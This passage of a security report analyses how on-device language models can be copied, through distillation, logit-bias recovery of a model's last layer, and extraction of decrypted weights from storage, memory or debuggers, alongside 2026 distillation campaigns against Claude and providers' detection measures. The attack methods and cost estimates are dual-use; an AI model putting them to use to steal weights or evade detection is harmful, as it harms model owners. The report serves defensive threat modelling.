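prompts a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds. Suppose it writes 30 tokens a second. This is an illustrative speed, three-quarters of the 40-token ceiling calculated earlier for a 1.5 GB model. If it did nothing but write, it would produce 2,592,000 tokens a day, or 12,960 answers of 200 tokens each.

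The real number would be lower. The device has to process each prompt before it can answer, which might take one second for a few hundred tokens. Continuous work also heats the device, and the system then slows it down, perhaps to half its speed. A quota may also stop the app for most of the day. The table applies these corrections one after another. The one-second delay, the halved speed and the one-hour quota are assumptions. Anyone assessing a real device should replace them, and the figure of 30 tokens a second, with measurements taken over several hours.

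| Assumption added at each step | Answers a day, one device | Answers a day, 100 devices |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 30 tokens a second without stopping | 12,960 | 1,296,000 |
| Takes one second to process each prompt | about 11,300 | about 1,130,000 |
| Runs at half speed because of heat | about 5,600 | about 563,000 |
| Has a quota of one hour's use a day | about 235 | about 23,500 |

The last row can apply only where there is a daily quota, as on Android, and Google's quota may be more or less than an hour. The third row is more relevant to a Mac, though one with a good fan might come closer to the second.

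Some of these figures could be too low. A device may be able to process prompts in batches, as a data centre does. Phi Silica uses another technique, speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. Both methods can raise output above what a token-by-token calculation suggests.

Developers got about 450 to 1,000 requests a day from Apple's cloud model, so a Mac that gives 5,600 answers a day provides roughly six to twelve times as many. An attacker would need the daily allowances of 560 to 1,250 users to match 100 such Macs. These comparisons are loose because they rest on reports from two developers, and vocaro's short prompts may have produced answers of fewer than 200 tokens.

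The cloud model has a smaller query budget because the provider chose to limit it. At 65 requests a minute, vocaro used up that budget in about a quarter of an hour. Without a limit, vocaro would have received more than 93,000 answers in a day at the same pace, far more than the Mac in the example could generate. Apple could halve the budget on its servers without asking anyone to install an update.

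Price is a less important difference between the two. Apple does not charge for each token, but most commercial services do. At an assumed $5 per million output tokens, 5,600 answers of 200 tokens would cost about $5.60 a day, excluding input charges. At that rate, a $1,000 laptop would take almost six months to pay for itself, even with free electricity. An attacker who already has a suitable laptop saves some money by using it, but one who would have to buy a hundred probably does not. The laptop's more important advantages are that nobody reviews the queries or can close the account.

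### How much the answers are worth

Sending many queries helps an attacker less if each answer reveals little, and the on-device interfaces limit what can be sent and received. The functions listed in Apple's *Foundation Models* return text or structured data, or let the model call a tool. None returns the probability the model gives to every possible token, which would tell an attacker much more than the single token it picked. Chrome lets extensions adjust how randomly the model picks its tokens, but ordinary web pages can do so only in a trial. Prompts also have to be short. The limit for prompt and answer together is 4,096 tokens on many Apple devices and 8,192 on newer Macs, according to apfel's developers, and Phi Silica can handle about 3,500.

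Filters restrict the answers further. RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, a report by security researchers, describes one filter that checks every input to Apple's on-device model and another that checks every output. The researchers knew of no way to call the model without these filters, but they found a way to get harmful text past both. On Windows, developers can adjust the filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, but Microsoft always blocks material in the most severe category.

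These filters look for harmful content, so they do little to protect a model from being copied. An attacker who wants to reproduce its skill at summarising e-mails can send it thousands of harmless ones. The filters are a greater obstacle for someone who wants the model to write threats or fraudulent messages, but that person can keep trying different wordings on their own device without alerting the vendor.

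The on-device model is also weaker than the models its maker runs in the cloud, so someone who wants training data for a capable general-purpose model would probably prefer a few hundred thousand answers from the cloud to a million from a phone. Other attackers may target the on-device model itself, for instance to imitate one of its features or find inputs that mislead it on other people's phones. A phone or laptop gives them access to that model and allows plenty of attempts.

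The calculation also assumes that the attacker must use the official interface. If they extract the weights, they can run the model on rented servers without the interface's quotas or filters, and the number of queries they can make is limited only by how much computing they can afford.

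## Measuring what can be copied through queries alone

An attacker with black-box access can try to copy a model from its outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) distinguishes two aims of such attacks: accuracy, where the copy performs about as well as the original on some kind of task, such as summarising e-mails, and fidelity, where it gives nearly the same output as the original on every input. Distillation mostly serves accuracy. High fidelity requires something close to the original weights, and the attack in the paper recovered only one layer of them from a large commercial model.

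### Copying behaviour from answers

To distil a model (the teacher), the attacker sends it many prompts, stores the answers and trains a second model (the student) on the pairs. The student is usually a working language model already, so the attacker does not have to teach it grammar or general knowledge.

At each position in a stored answer, the student assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it assigns probability *q* to the token that the teacher wrote, the penalty is −log *q*, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty. After enough examples, the student tends to answer as the teacher would, even on new prompts of a similar kind, but the two may differ widely on prompts unlike any in the training set.

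Many cloud models write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, and a student model trained on that reasoning can learn the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls these transcripts the most valuable data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Attackers can also have the teacher model grade the student's attempts at a task, then train the student to reinforce whatever earned a high grade.

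Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones. It becomes an attack when the teacher's owner has not agreed to it.

### Recovering a layer from output scores

Carlini and colleagues used queries to recover actual weights, which distillation does not do. Their method depends on the last step of the model's computation. Before choosing a token, a model represents the text so far as a list of *d* numbers, called the hidden state, where *d* is the model's width. The last layer is a matrix *W* with one row for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary and *d* columns. Multiplying *W* by the hidden state gives *V* scores, one per token, which the software converts into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The 2023 LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

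Suppose a tiny model has three tokens and a width of two, and the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A hidden state (*a*, *b*) then produces the scores *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. The third score is the sum of the first two for every prompt, so the score vectors have three entries but all lie in one plane. Similarly, a real model's score vectors have *V* entries but lie in a subspace of only *d* dimensions, because each is a weighted sum of the *d* columns of *W*.

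An attacker who collects score vectors for random prompts can therefore count how many are independent, meaning not mixtures of the others. The count rises with each query until it reaches *d* and then stops. Rounding errors blur it slightly, so the researchers used singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies and measures the variation in each. The values are large for the *d* real directions and tiny for those that come from rounding. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model 2,048 wide, the drop from large to tiny values came at 2,047. The method came within one of the true width for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

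The same calculation recovers the last layer, *W*, multiplied by an unknown *d* × *d* matrix *G*. An attacker cannot determine *G* from the outputs, because a model with last layer *WG* and hidden states multiplied by the inverse of *G* would produce exactly the same scores. The researchers compared the recovered layer with the true weights, using the best-fitting *G*, and found errors 100 to 500 times smaller than those of a random matrix.

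The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned full score vectors. OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers biased different tokens in successive queries to bring each one into the top five, and reconstructed the full vector from the results. This took millions of queries, but they were short and cheap.

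| OpenAI model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

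OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed the widths. Afterwards, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had proposed several such changes, including a ban on requests that both use the bias and ask for probabilities, because combining them made the attack about ten times cheaper. Hiding the probabilities does not fully prevent the attack if the bias remains, because one version used only the bias and the token that the model output. That version needed 3.7 queries for each score instead of a quarter of a query.

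The attack recovers only the model's last layer. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, which do not combine their inputs in the same simple linear way. They also saw no immediate practical use for the last layer alone, which is not enough to run the model.

### What on-device interfaces return

Apple's framework returns no scores, and Google's AICore and Chrome likewise return text. An assessor looking at any other interface, such as the one for Phi Silica, should check whether it returns probabilities for individual tokens and whether it has a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely.

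If each answer came with a full score vector, an attacker could collect enough vectors to find a width of 2,048 in under four hours, at the rate of 12,960 answers a day calculated earlier for one device. With text alone, the attacker has to estimate probabilities by repeating a prompt and counting the results. Measuring a token's probability of 1 per cent to within a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 repetitions, which give only one rough number for one prompt. The attack needs thousands of accurate numbers for each of thousands of prompts.

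Sampling settings can make this easier. Carlini and colleagues warn that letting users freely set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, and the number of top tokens it may pick from could also leak scores. Google should consider this risk before it makes Chrome's sampling settings, now limited to extensions, available to all web pages.

The scores still exist inside the device, because the software needs them to choose a token. Someone who controls that software could read them, but probably already has white-box access and doesn't need to work backwards from them. The width is hardly secret on a device either, since the computation graph supplied with the weights must specify the size of each matrix.

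### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation needs only a model's text output, and cloud providers have caught companies doing it on a large scale. On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary, in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the full reasoning. It also has defences that can make the answers less useful for training a student model. Google did not say how many accounts took part, and it attributed extraction attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world.

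OpenAI made its accusation in a letter to a US House committee the same month. Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes the letter as alleging that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote code to collect outputs "for distillation in programmatic ways". The employees also allegedly reached OpenAI's models through outside routing services that hid where the requests came from. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI suggested in the letter that distillation had continued despite its attempts to block it.

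Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, counted in exchanges (a request and its answer). In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories had drawn over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered activity up to August. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists the September figures by company.

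| Company accused by Anthropic | Period or date of disclosure | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | disclosed in February | over 150,000 | part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | disclosed in February | over 3.4 million | hundreds |
| MiniMax | disclosed in February | over 13 million | part of the 24,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
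| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |

These counts are Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot check them against its logs. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer CNBC's requests for comment, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. Two days before the September report, the FBI and two other US security agencies made similar accusations, naming six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

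The methods varied. Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request so that Claude would reveal its reasoning. Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. SenseTime, another of the accused companies, used Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. A buyer of transcripts sends no queries, so the provider can at best detect the seller.

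### How the providers caught them

A single distillation prompt can look like ordinary work. Anthropic gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The company matched IP addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Alibaba's fixed instruction let Anthropic link more than 3,500 accounts to one operation.

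Bans alone did not stop the campaigns, because resellers run large networks of accounts and replace each account the provider closes. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic responded in February with detection software, shared its findings with other companies and tightened checks on the types of account that fraudsters used most, such as those for students and start-ups. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) pointed out that providers have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

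In October, Anthropic claimed much better results in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), saying that early evidence showed a fall of around 90 to 99 per cent in harvested data. The company made it harder to move reasoning data between accounts, added a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and began billing persistent abusers for blocked requests. It banned tens of thousands of accounts and reported a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent for the classifier, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also encrypts Claude's reasoning when it passes through a developer's software, and may drop the encrypted blocks if someone has altered earlier parts of the conversation.

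These defences mainly protect the reasoning. A distiller who gets past the account checks can still train on Claude's final answers, which Anthropic has to show its customers. The gains also may not last. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that stopping distillation completely was very hard but that slowing it was worth the effort. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, was already doubtful before the new measures, and the think tank CNAS (2026) judged the June defences insufficient.

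### One campaign in device-days

Alibaba's alleged campaign was the largest that Anthropic had measured. At 12,960 answers a day, one device would take

151,000,000 / 12,960 ≈ 11,650 days

to give as many answers. About 127 devices could do it in the 92 days from May to July. To match the campaign's peak of nearly three million exchanges a day would take about 230. With allowances for prompt processing and heat, which cut the estimate to 5,600 answers a day, the total rises to about 27,000 device-days, or some 290 devices for the three months.

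The campaign averaged about 470 exchanges a day on each of its 3,500 accounts. A laptop running at the full rate would do the work of 28 of these accounts, and a slower one the work of about twelve, with no risk of a ban.

The saving in money is less impressive. At $1,000 each, 127 laptops would cost $127,000. A cloud service would charge $151,000 for 151 million answers of 200 tokens, at the $5 per million output tokens assumed earlier. The best models cost more (Exame quotes $50 per million for Anthropic's Fable), but no laptop gives Fable's answers.

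The comparison also assumes that every exchange is 200 tokens long. Alibaba wanted Claude's reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens. If its exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, the same devices would need ten times as long, about 116,500 device-days at the faster rate. Many on-device models would have trouble producing such long reasoning because their limit of about 4,000 tokens covers both the prompt and the answer. Coding sessions, which MiniMax and Moonshot wanted, often need far more than that. Most importantly, the calculation counts answers but doesn't measure how much each one could improve a student model trained on it.

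### Whether free local queries make copying worse

The argument that on-device models are easier to copy through queries rests mainly on detection. Nearly everything that exposed the cloud campaigns came from the provider's own records: accounts, payments, addresses, and repeated prompts. Apple and Google would have few or none of these for queries run on a laptop. They would also have difficulty giving worse answers to suspected copiers, who could test any such defence on their own machines. No on-device vendor has anything comparable to Anthropic's October measures. If those measures had reduced Alibaba's exchanges by the same 90 to 99 per cent, between 1.5 and 15 million would have remained.

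But distillers choose their teachers for quality. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's skills in computer security and turned to the older Opus 4.6 when Fable proved too well defended. These companies would gain little from a phone model with three or four billion parameters, since they already make much stronger models. Copiers with fewer resources also have a better option, since they can download Gemma 4, the public relative of Gemini Nano 4, and use it as a teacher on rented servers, with access to all of its scores.

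No provider has disclosed a distillation campaign against an on-device model. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because vendors that don't store prompts would probably not notice one. The lower quality of on-device models' answers is a better reason to think that large campaigns are unlikely.

An attacker who wants a particular on-device model would also do better to take its weights, if the device's protections allow it. The weights provide an exact copy that works equally well on every task, whereas training on even 151 million answers produces only an imitation. Distillation makes more sense when the weights are well protected, or when the attacker knows how to train models but not how to break into a device.

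Copying through free local queries is most useful for a narrow feature. Suppose a developer has trained an adapter on private examples of customer letters, and a rival wants a model that writes similar letters. If 50,000 examples are enough, one laptop could generate them in about four days at the full rate, or nine at the slower one. The base model's weakness at other tasks would not matter to the rival, and neither the developer nor the maker of the base model would be likely to notice the copying. If the model ran on a server, the developer could at least limit each customer's requests and check the logs for large numbers of similar prompts.

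## Tracing where the weights are exposed on the device

To get the weights themselves, rather than an imitation trained on the model's answers, an attacker has to reach them while they are unencrypted. This is possible with every on-device model, because the device has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that protection must cover the file the developer ships and every form in which a device stores, loads, transforms or holds the model.

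The table below follows the weights from the company's server to the accelerator, the part of the device that does most of the arithmetic.

| Stage | State of the weights | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|
| Company's server | In the clear while engineers train, compress and package the model | Staff with access, and anyone who breaks in |
| Download | Encrypted in transit; the file may have its own encryption too | Whoever receives the file, if it has no encryption of its own |
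| Storage | In the clear or encrypted, as the developer chose | If in the clear, anyone who can open the file |
| Loading | Decrypted into working memory | Whoever controls the operating system or the app's process |
| Computation | In the clear in memory that the accelerator reads | The same people, and on some laptops someone who taps the hardware |
| Update | Old and new versions may both exist | Anyone who kept a readable copy of the old one |

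A cloud-hosted model goes through similar stages, but on machines that its provider controls.

### Reading a model from storage

An ordinary app reaches a phone as machine instructions, which are hard to turn back into readable code. A model usually comes as a data file containing its operations and weights, which a separate inference engine runs. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, point out that developers rely on a small number of engines, most of them open source, and that each engine's files have recognisable features. Someone searching an app for a model therefore knows what to look for, and can often run the model in the same engine.

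The three researchers, who work at Skyld AI, tried this on SafetyCore, a Google system service that detects nudity in images so that Google Messages can blur them. They found the model unencrypted among the files the service had downloaded to a Pixel 6. Its weights were stored as 8-bit integers, which the researchers converted back to decimals using the quantization formula given earlier, with a correction for the integer that represents zero. They saw no significant difference between the converted model and the original, so quantization had not protected the model.

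Apple leaves many of its smaller models readable too. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 files and bundles for Core ML, Apple's framework for running models, from six system images and two devices. They found readable weights in 368 of them, or 32 per cent. The rest were not necessarily encrypted, since the team's software recognised no encryption in any of the formats it examined. The test counted weight files as readable even when every sampled number was the same, and a stricter version cut the number of readable weight files from 281 to 238 and their total size by about half. The collection also contains many duplicates, because Apple ships identical files on different systems.

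Much of this required no attack on a phone, because Apple distributes its firmware publicly and the team could open the system images on a computer. Apple stores the operating system's built-in models on a sealed part of the device's storage, which the device checks for changes when it starts. The seal protects the models from being permanently changed, but someone with administrator control can still read them.

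The study examined small models for single tasks, such as sorting text messages, and the newest systems it examined were version 26. AFM 3 arrived with version 27, so the results do not show whether Apple encrypts its current language models.

### Core ML's encryption, step by step

Developers who put their own model in an app can have Core ML encrypt it. Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020) introduced the procedure, which works as follows:

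1. The developer requests a key through Xcode, Apple's programming tool. Apple's servers generate the key, keep one copy and send another to the developer.
2. Xcode compiles the model and encrypts the result. For a model built into the app, it does this only if the developer adds a setting, which Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* describes.
3. The customer receives the encrypted model inside the app or as a separate download from Apple.
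4. When the app first loads the model, the operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it securely on the device.
5. Core ML decrypts the model into memory. The copy in storage stays encrypted, and the app can load it again later without a network connection.

*From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) identifies the cipher as AES-128, a widely used standard with a 128-bit key. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need around ten trillion years to try all 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) of them, so an attacker has to find the key or wait for the device to use it.

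The device makes this possible because it holds both the encrypted file and the key. If *C* is the encrypted file, *k* the key and *D* the decryption function, the device obtains the weights by computing

*W* = *D*(*k*, *C*).

An attacker who learns the key *k* can decrypt the weights on another computer, and one who can read the decrypted weights *W* from memory does not need *k*. With encryption, the device no longer has to hide the large weight file, but it must hide the 16-byte key and, while the model runs, the decrypted weights.

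FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles both the key's download and the model's decryption, and Apple has heavily obfuscated its code. Pastuszak, a security consultant, could not extract the key or decrypt the model file. He could still use the model by attaching a debugger to the running app and sending the model his own inputs. This gave him black-box access without going through the app's normal controls, so he would also have bypassed any query limits the developer had built into them. He did not report copying the decrypted weights from memory.

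Apple says little about how the decrypted copy reaches memory. An error message quoted in *Encrypted CoreML model load fails with vague error*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, suggests that the operating system decrypts the file while mapping it into the app's memory. If so, the barriers between apps should keep other apps from reading the weights, but would not stop someone who controls the operating system.

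Core ML avoids a basic mistake that Nayan and colleagues note in some other apps, whose developers shipped the key in the same package as the encrypted model. Anyone who unpacked such an app could decrypt the model. Core ML fetches the key separately, but this makes the app depend on Apple's server. One developer asked in *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access* whether the device could fetch the key at installation, when the customer is sure to be online. The reply confirmed that the device fetches the key only when the app loads the model. Another developer reported in *ML models failed to decrypt and load* that a released app had stopped working for some customers, with no change to its code, because the server could find no record of the key.

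Because of this dependence, the developer can do little to contain a leak. Withdrawing the key would probably stop new customers from loading the model, but a device that already had the key could keep running it offline. A cloud provider, by contrast, can cut off one account and leave the others working.

### Whom encryption at rest keeps out

Encryption in storage is useful against people who have the model file but not a device that will decrypt it. Someone who downloads an app and unpacks it on a computer gets only the encrypted model, as does a rival who scans thousands of apps automatically. Nayan and colleagues consider even conventional encryption highly effective against extraction on that scale, because an attacker then has to run each app, get it to load its model and find the model in memory. Some apps also require an account before they can be used.

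Phones also encrypt all their storage. This keeps out a thief who doesn't know the passcode, but the attacker who owns the device knows it and can have the phone decrypt the storage.

Slowing extraction helps most against an attacker who wants many different models. It helps less with Gemini Nano or AFM 3, since one success is enough and an attacker might reasonably spend months on it. Attackers are less likely to put that much effort into extracting a model from a little-known app.

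### In memory and on the accelerator

A dense model such as AFM 3 Core must be entirely in memory while it runs, so anyone who can read that memory can, in principle, copy the whole model.

Apps and ordinary users cannot normally read another program's memory on a phone. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes running language models inside a phone's TEE, identifies jailbreaking as the main danger, because it removes the operating system's restrictions and lets an untrusted user reach the weights. The owner of a Windows laptop usually needs no jailbreak to reach them. Copying a 1.5 GB model within a single machine takes seconds or minutes.

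Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but Nayan and colleagues judge it far from practical for real applications because it slows the calculation so much. Current phones and laptops therefore need an unencrypted copy of the weights somewhere.

The accelerator can add another point of exposure. In a computer with a separate graphics card, the weights travel from main memory to the card over a PCIe connection. Nayan and colleagues describe the Hermes attack, which recovered complete neural networks by recording unencrypted traffic on this connection, although its success depended on how much data the recording device could hold. Phones usually have the processor and accelerator on a single chip, so they have no such connection to tap.

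Most of the other hardware attacks in their survey use side channels such as power consumption or memory timing. Many recover only the architecture, which is rarely much of a secret for an on-device model. Several also require the attacker to run software alongside the victim's or share memory with it. Nayan and colleagues doubt that attackers could often do this unnoticed in practice, but being noticed matters little to someone attacking their own phone.

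### What an update leaves behind

An update changes which weights a company distributes from then on, but customers do not all receive it at once. Apple warns developers who deliver models through its cloud that each device controls when it downloads the new version. Until then, the old version stays in use and the device's owner can copy its file.

Better encryption in a new release does not protect earlier releases. Agyemang and colleagues found unencrypted weights in the firmware for iOS 12, which most iPhones stopped running years ago. An attacker who fails against the current version of a model can look for an older one with weaker protection, and may gain nearly as much if the two versions are similar.

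### How often apps lose their models

The largest count of exposed models, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), is now several years old. It covered 46,753 Android apps from three stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the device. Of these, 602 (41 per cent) did not protect their models at all. The study counted only encryption as protection and detected it by measuring how random each file looked, because a well-encrypted file is almost indistinguishable from random data, while a plain model file has patterns.

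| App store | Apps collected | Apps with on-device models | Share of those apps that encrypted their models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 26% |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 59% |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 66% |
| All three | 46,753 | 1,468 | 59% |

The two Chinese stores had much higher rates of encryption, partly because many of their apps used commercial face-recognition software whose makers supplied it.

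The researchers then used common tools on their own phones to try to extract decrypted models from memory. They chose 82 apps, managed to start the machine-learning feature in 29, and extracted models from 18 of those. That is 62 per cent, although the paper gives 66, which later work often repeats. The rate across all 82 apps was 22 per cent, but most of the other failures had little to do with encryption. For instance, some apps would not start the feature without a local bank account or phone number. The researchers had also picked the Chinese apps partly for the popularity of their models, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for encrypted apps in general.

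The 18 models put 347 apps at risk, because those apps all used the same models with the same protection. Extra layers of encryption did not help much. One lending app encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the package, but the researchers still found the decrypted models in memory. In 12 of the 15 cases they list, they captured the model just before the app released the memory it occupied, which means the app had not erased it after use. Of the 12 companies they contacted, five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect their models.

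Later work has mostly confirmed the weakness without repeating the count. In 2024, Nayan and colleagues reviewed and re-tested published attacks and defences but did not conduct a new survey of apps. They cite a smaller survey from 2019, in which Xu and colleagues extracted 211 models from 16,500 apps on Google Play and found that only 19.2 per cent of the models were encrypted. Nayan and colleagues concluded from the attacks they reviewed that encrypting the app's files was not enough, but found that such attacks still required some manual work and a good knowledge of the inference engine.

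A stolen file may also be hard to use if the thief does not know what input the model takes. This obstacle seems to be shrinking. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites DeMistify, a tool that automatically extracts models from apps and reuses the parts of each app that work with them. DeMistify ran 82.73 per cent of the models.

These percentages do not apply to today's language models. The models that Sun and colleagues extracted were at most 20 MB, mostly handled faces, identity cards and photographs, and came from third-party apps. Apple and Google control the operating system as well as the model, so they can make the model's memory much harder to reach. But a language model takes and returns text, so a thief can skip most of the work of figuring out what the input means.

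### What has leaked from Gemini Nano

In 2024, someone took a Gemini Nano model file from a test version of Chrome and posted it publicly. The person reported that existing software could load the file and that, in some testing, the model seemed to have had at least some training to follow instructions. Google had therefore shipped weights that a user could take from the browser and run elsewhere.

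Chrome still stores the model on users' computers. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) reported that in May 2026 some people who noticed a file of several gigabytes suspected a virus, and that Google confirmed it was Gemini Nano. Google said that the model supports functions such as scam detection and that it had been introducing a setting to remove the model since February. Users without the setting could find and delete the file themselves, so anyone who wanted to copy it could easily do so.

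The current file may be harder to use than the 2024 one, because Google may have changed its format or encrypted it. Google's statement did not address this. If the file is encrypted, Chrome must still be able to decrypt the weights on the same computer, so encryption would probably only delay a determined owner.

There is less evidence about phones. Google left the model for at least one Android system service, SafetyCore, unencrypted in 2025. But SafetyCore is separate from AICore, and Google may store Gemini Nano differently. There seem to be no public reports of anyone extracting Gemini Nano 4 from a phone.

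### How Apple shared its earlier model

Apple gave outside developers a version of its language model that they could run on their own computers. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit, made for the version 26 systems, that let developers train adapters for the on-device model. It included the files for the base model and for a smaller draft model that speeds up the answers. Any member of the Apple Developer Program could download the toolkit after accepting the terms, and run the files on a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or on a Linux machine with a graphics processor. Members needed Apple's separate permission only to release an adapter to customers.

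The training software has to work backwards through the base model's layers to calculate how each change to an adapter would affect the final answer, and this requires the layers' weights. Developers with the toolkit therefore very probably had white-box access to the base model, though perhaps not in the same compressed form as on an iPhone.

This distribution was licensed, but it matters to a threat model because it gave attackers a way to get the version 26 model without defeating an iPhone's protections. While the toolkit was available, an attacker could join the programme, accept the terms and then break them. Apple's main safeguards against this were the contract and its knowledge of who had joined.

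Apple has since closed this route for new models. The toolkit's last release does not work with version 27, and a developer who asked for an update in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, was told that Apple no longer supports adapters. The reply gave no reason. Security may have been a factor, as may the work of supporting adapters that developers had to retrain for each new base model. The change does not affect copies of the older model that developers already have.

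In 2025, people outside Apple also decrypted the files of its on-device safety filters. No one seems to have reported decrypting the weights of AFM 3. By early October 2026, the models had been on customers' devices for less than a month, so the lack of a report is weak evidence that the weights are secure.

### A 20-billion-parameter model in flash

AFM 3 Core Advanced keeps most of its 20 billion weights in flash even while it runs, so working memory may hold only 5 to 20 per cent of them. An attacker who copied the memory once would get only that part of the model, but could get all of AFM 3 Core in the same way.

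An attacker might get around this by sending varied prompts and saving each new set of experts that the phone loads. Apple does not say exactly what proportion of the active weights all prompts share. Suppose that 4 billion weights are active and half of them are shared. The other 2 billion then come from a pool of 18 billion, so each selection reveals one-ninth of the pool. If the selections were random and independent, the share of the pool still unseen after *n* selections would be, on average,

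(1 − 1/9)^*n*.

This is about 31 per cent after 10 selections and just under 1 per cent after 40. Real selections depend on the prompt, and some experts may be used for rare languages or tasks, so the last few per cent could take far longer. Still, several thousand prompts would take less than a day at the 5,600 answers a day calculated earlier for a warm device, although this larger model may be slower.

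An attacker who could read the full copy in flash would not need any of this. Apple's description of the design explains how it saves memory and time but does not mention encryption. Protecting the stored file matters more for this model than for a smaller one, because storage is the only place on the device where an attacker could find all 20 billion weights at once.

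## Protecting the weights while the model runs

A developer has two main ways to protect the weights after the device has decrypted them. One is to run the whole model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The other is a *TEE-shielded partition*, in which the TEE runs the light operations and sends the heavy ones, with disguised weights, to an unprotected accelerator.

Both designs aim to leave the device's owner with only black-box access, so neither prevents distillation.

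### Arm TrustZone and its limits

Many phones already have a TEE based on TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides the hardware into a normal side and a secure side. The normal side runs Android or a similar system and the user's apps. The secure side runs its own small operating system and a few trusted programs. A memory controller stops software on the normal side from reading the secure side's memory, even if an attacker has taken over Android. A second controller determines which side can use each peripheral, such as a fingerprint sensor or an accelerator.

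Engineers designed the software on the secure side for small tasks, and a language model needs far more memory. TrustZone can protect only eight regions of memory, and each must be one unbroken stretch. A phone could reserve several gigabytes when it starts, but Android could then never use that memory. If the phone waits until a request arrives, it must first move other programs' data out of the way. *TZ-LLM* reports that a simple design of this kind added 11.6 seconds before the first token with Llama-3-8B, an open model that fills about 8 GB at 8 bits per weight. Clearing the memory took up to 4.2 seconds, starting the software took 2.3, and decrypting the weights took 0.9. Most of the remaining time was spent reading the weights from flash.

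The other obstacle is that phones usually assign the accelerator to the normal side, where apps use it for jobs such as retouching photos. Without it, the test machine's main processor took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. The accelerator made this prefill stage 12.5 times as fast, but decode only 1.3 times as fast.

Sharing the accelerator between the two sides normally requires a full driver on each. Restarting the test machine's standard driver takes 32 milliseconds at every switch. The driver would also add an estimated 60,000 lines of code to the secure side, where any flaw could expose the weights.

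### How TZ-LLM runs a whole model in the TEE

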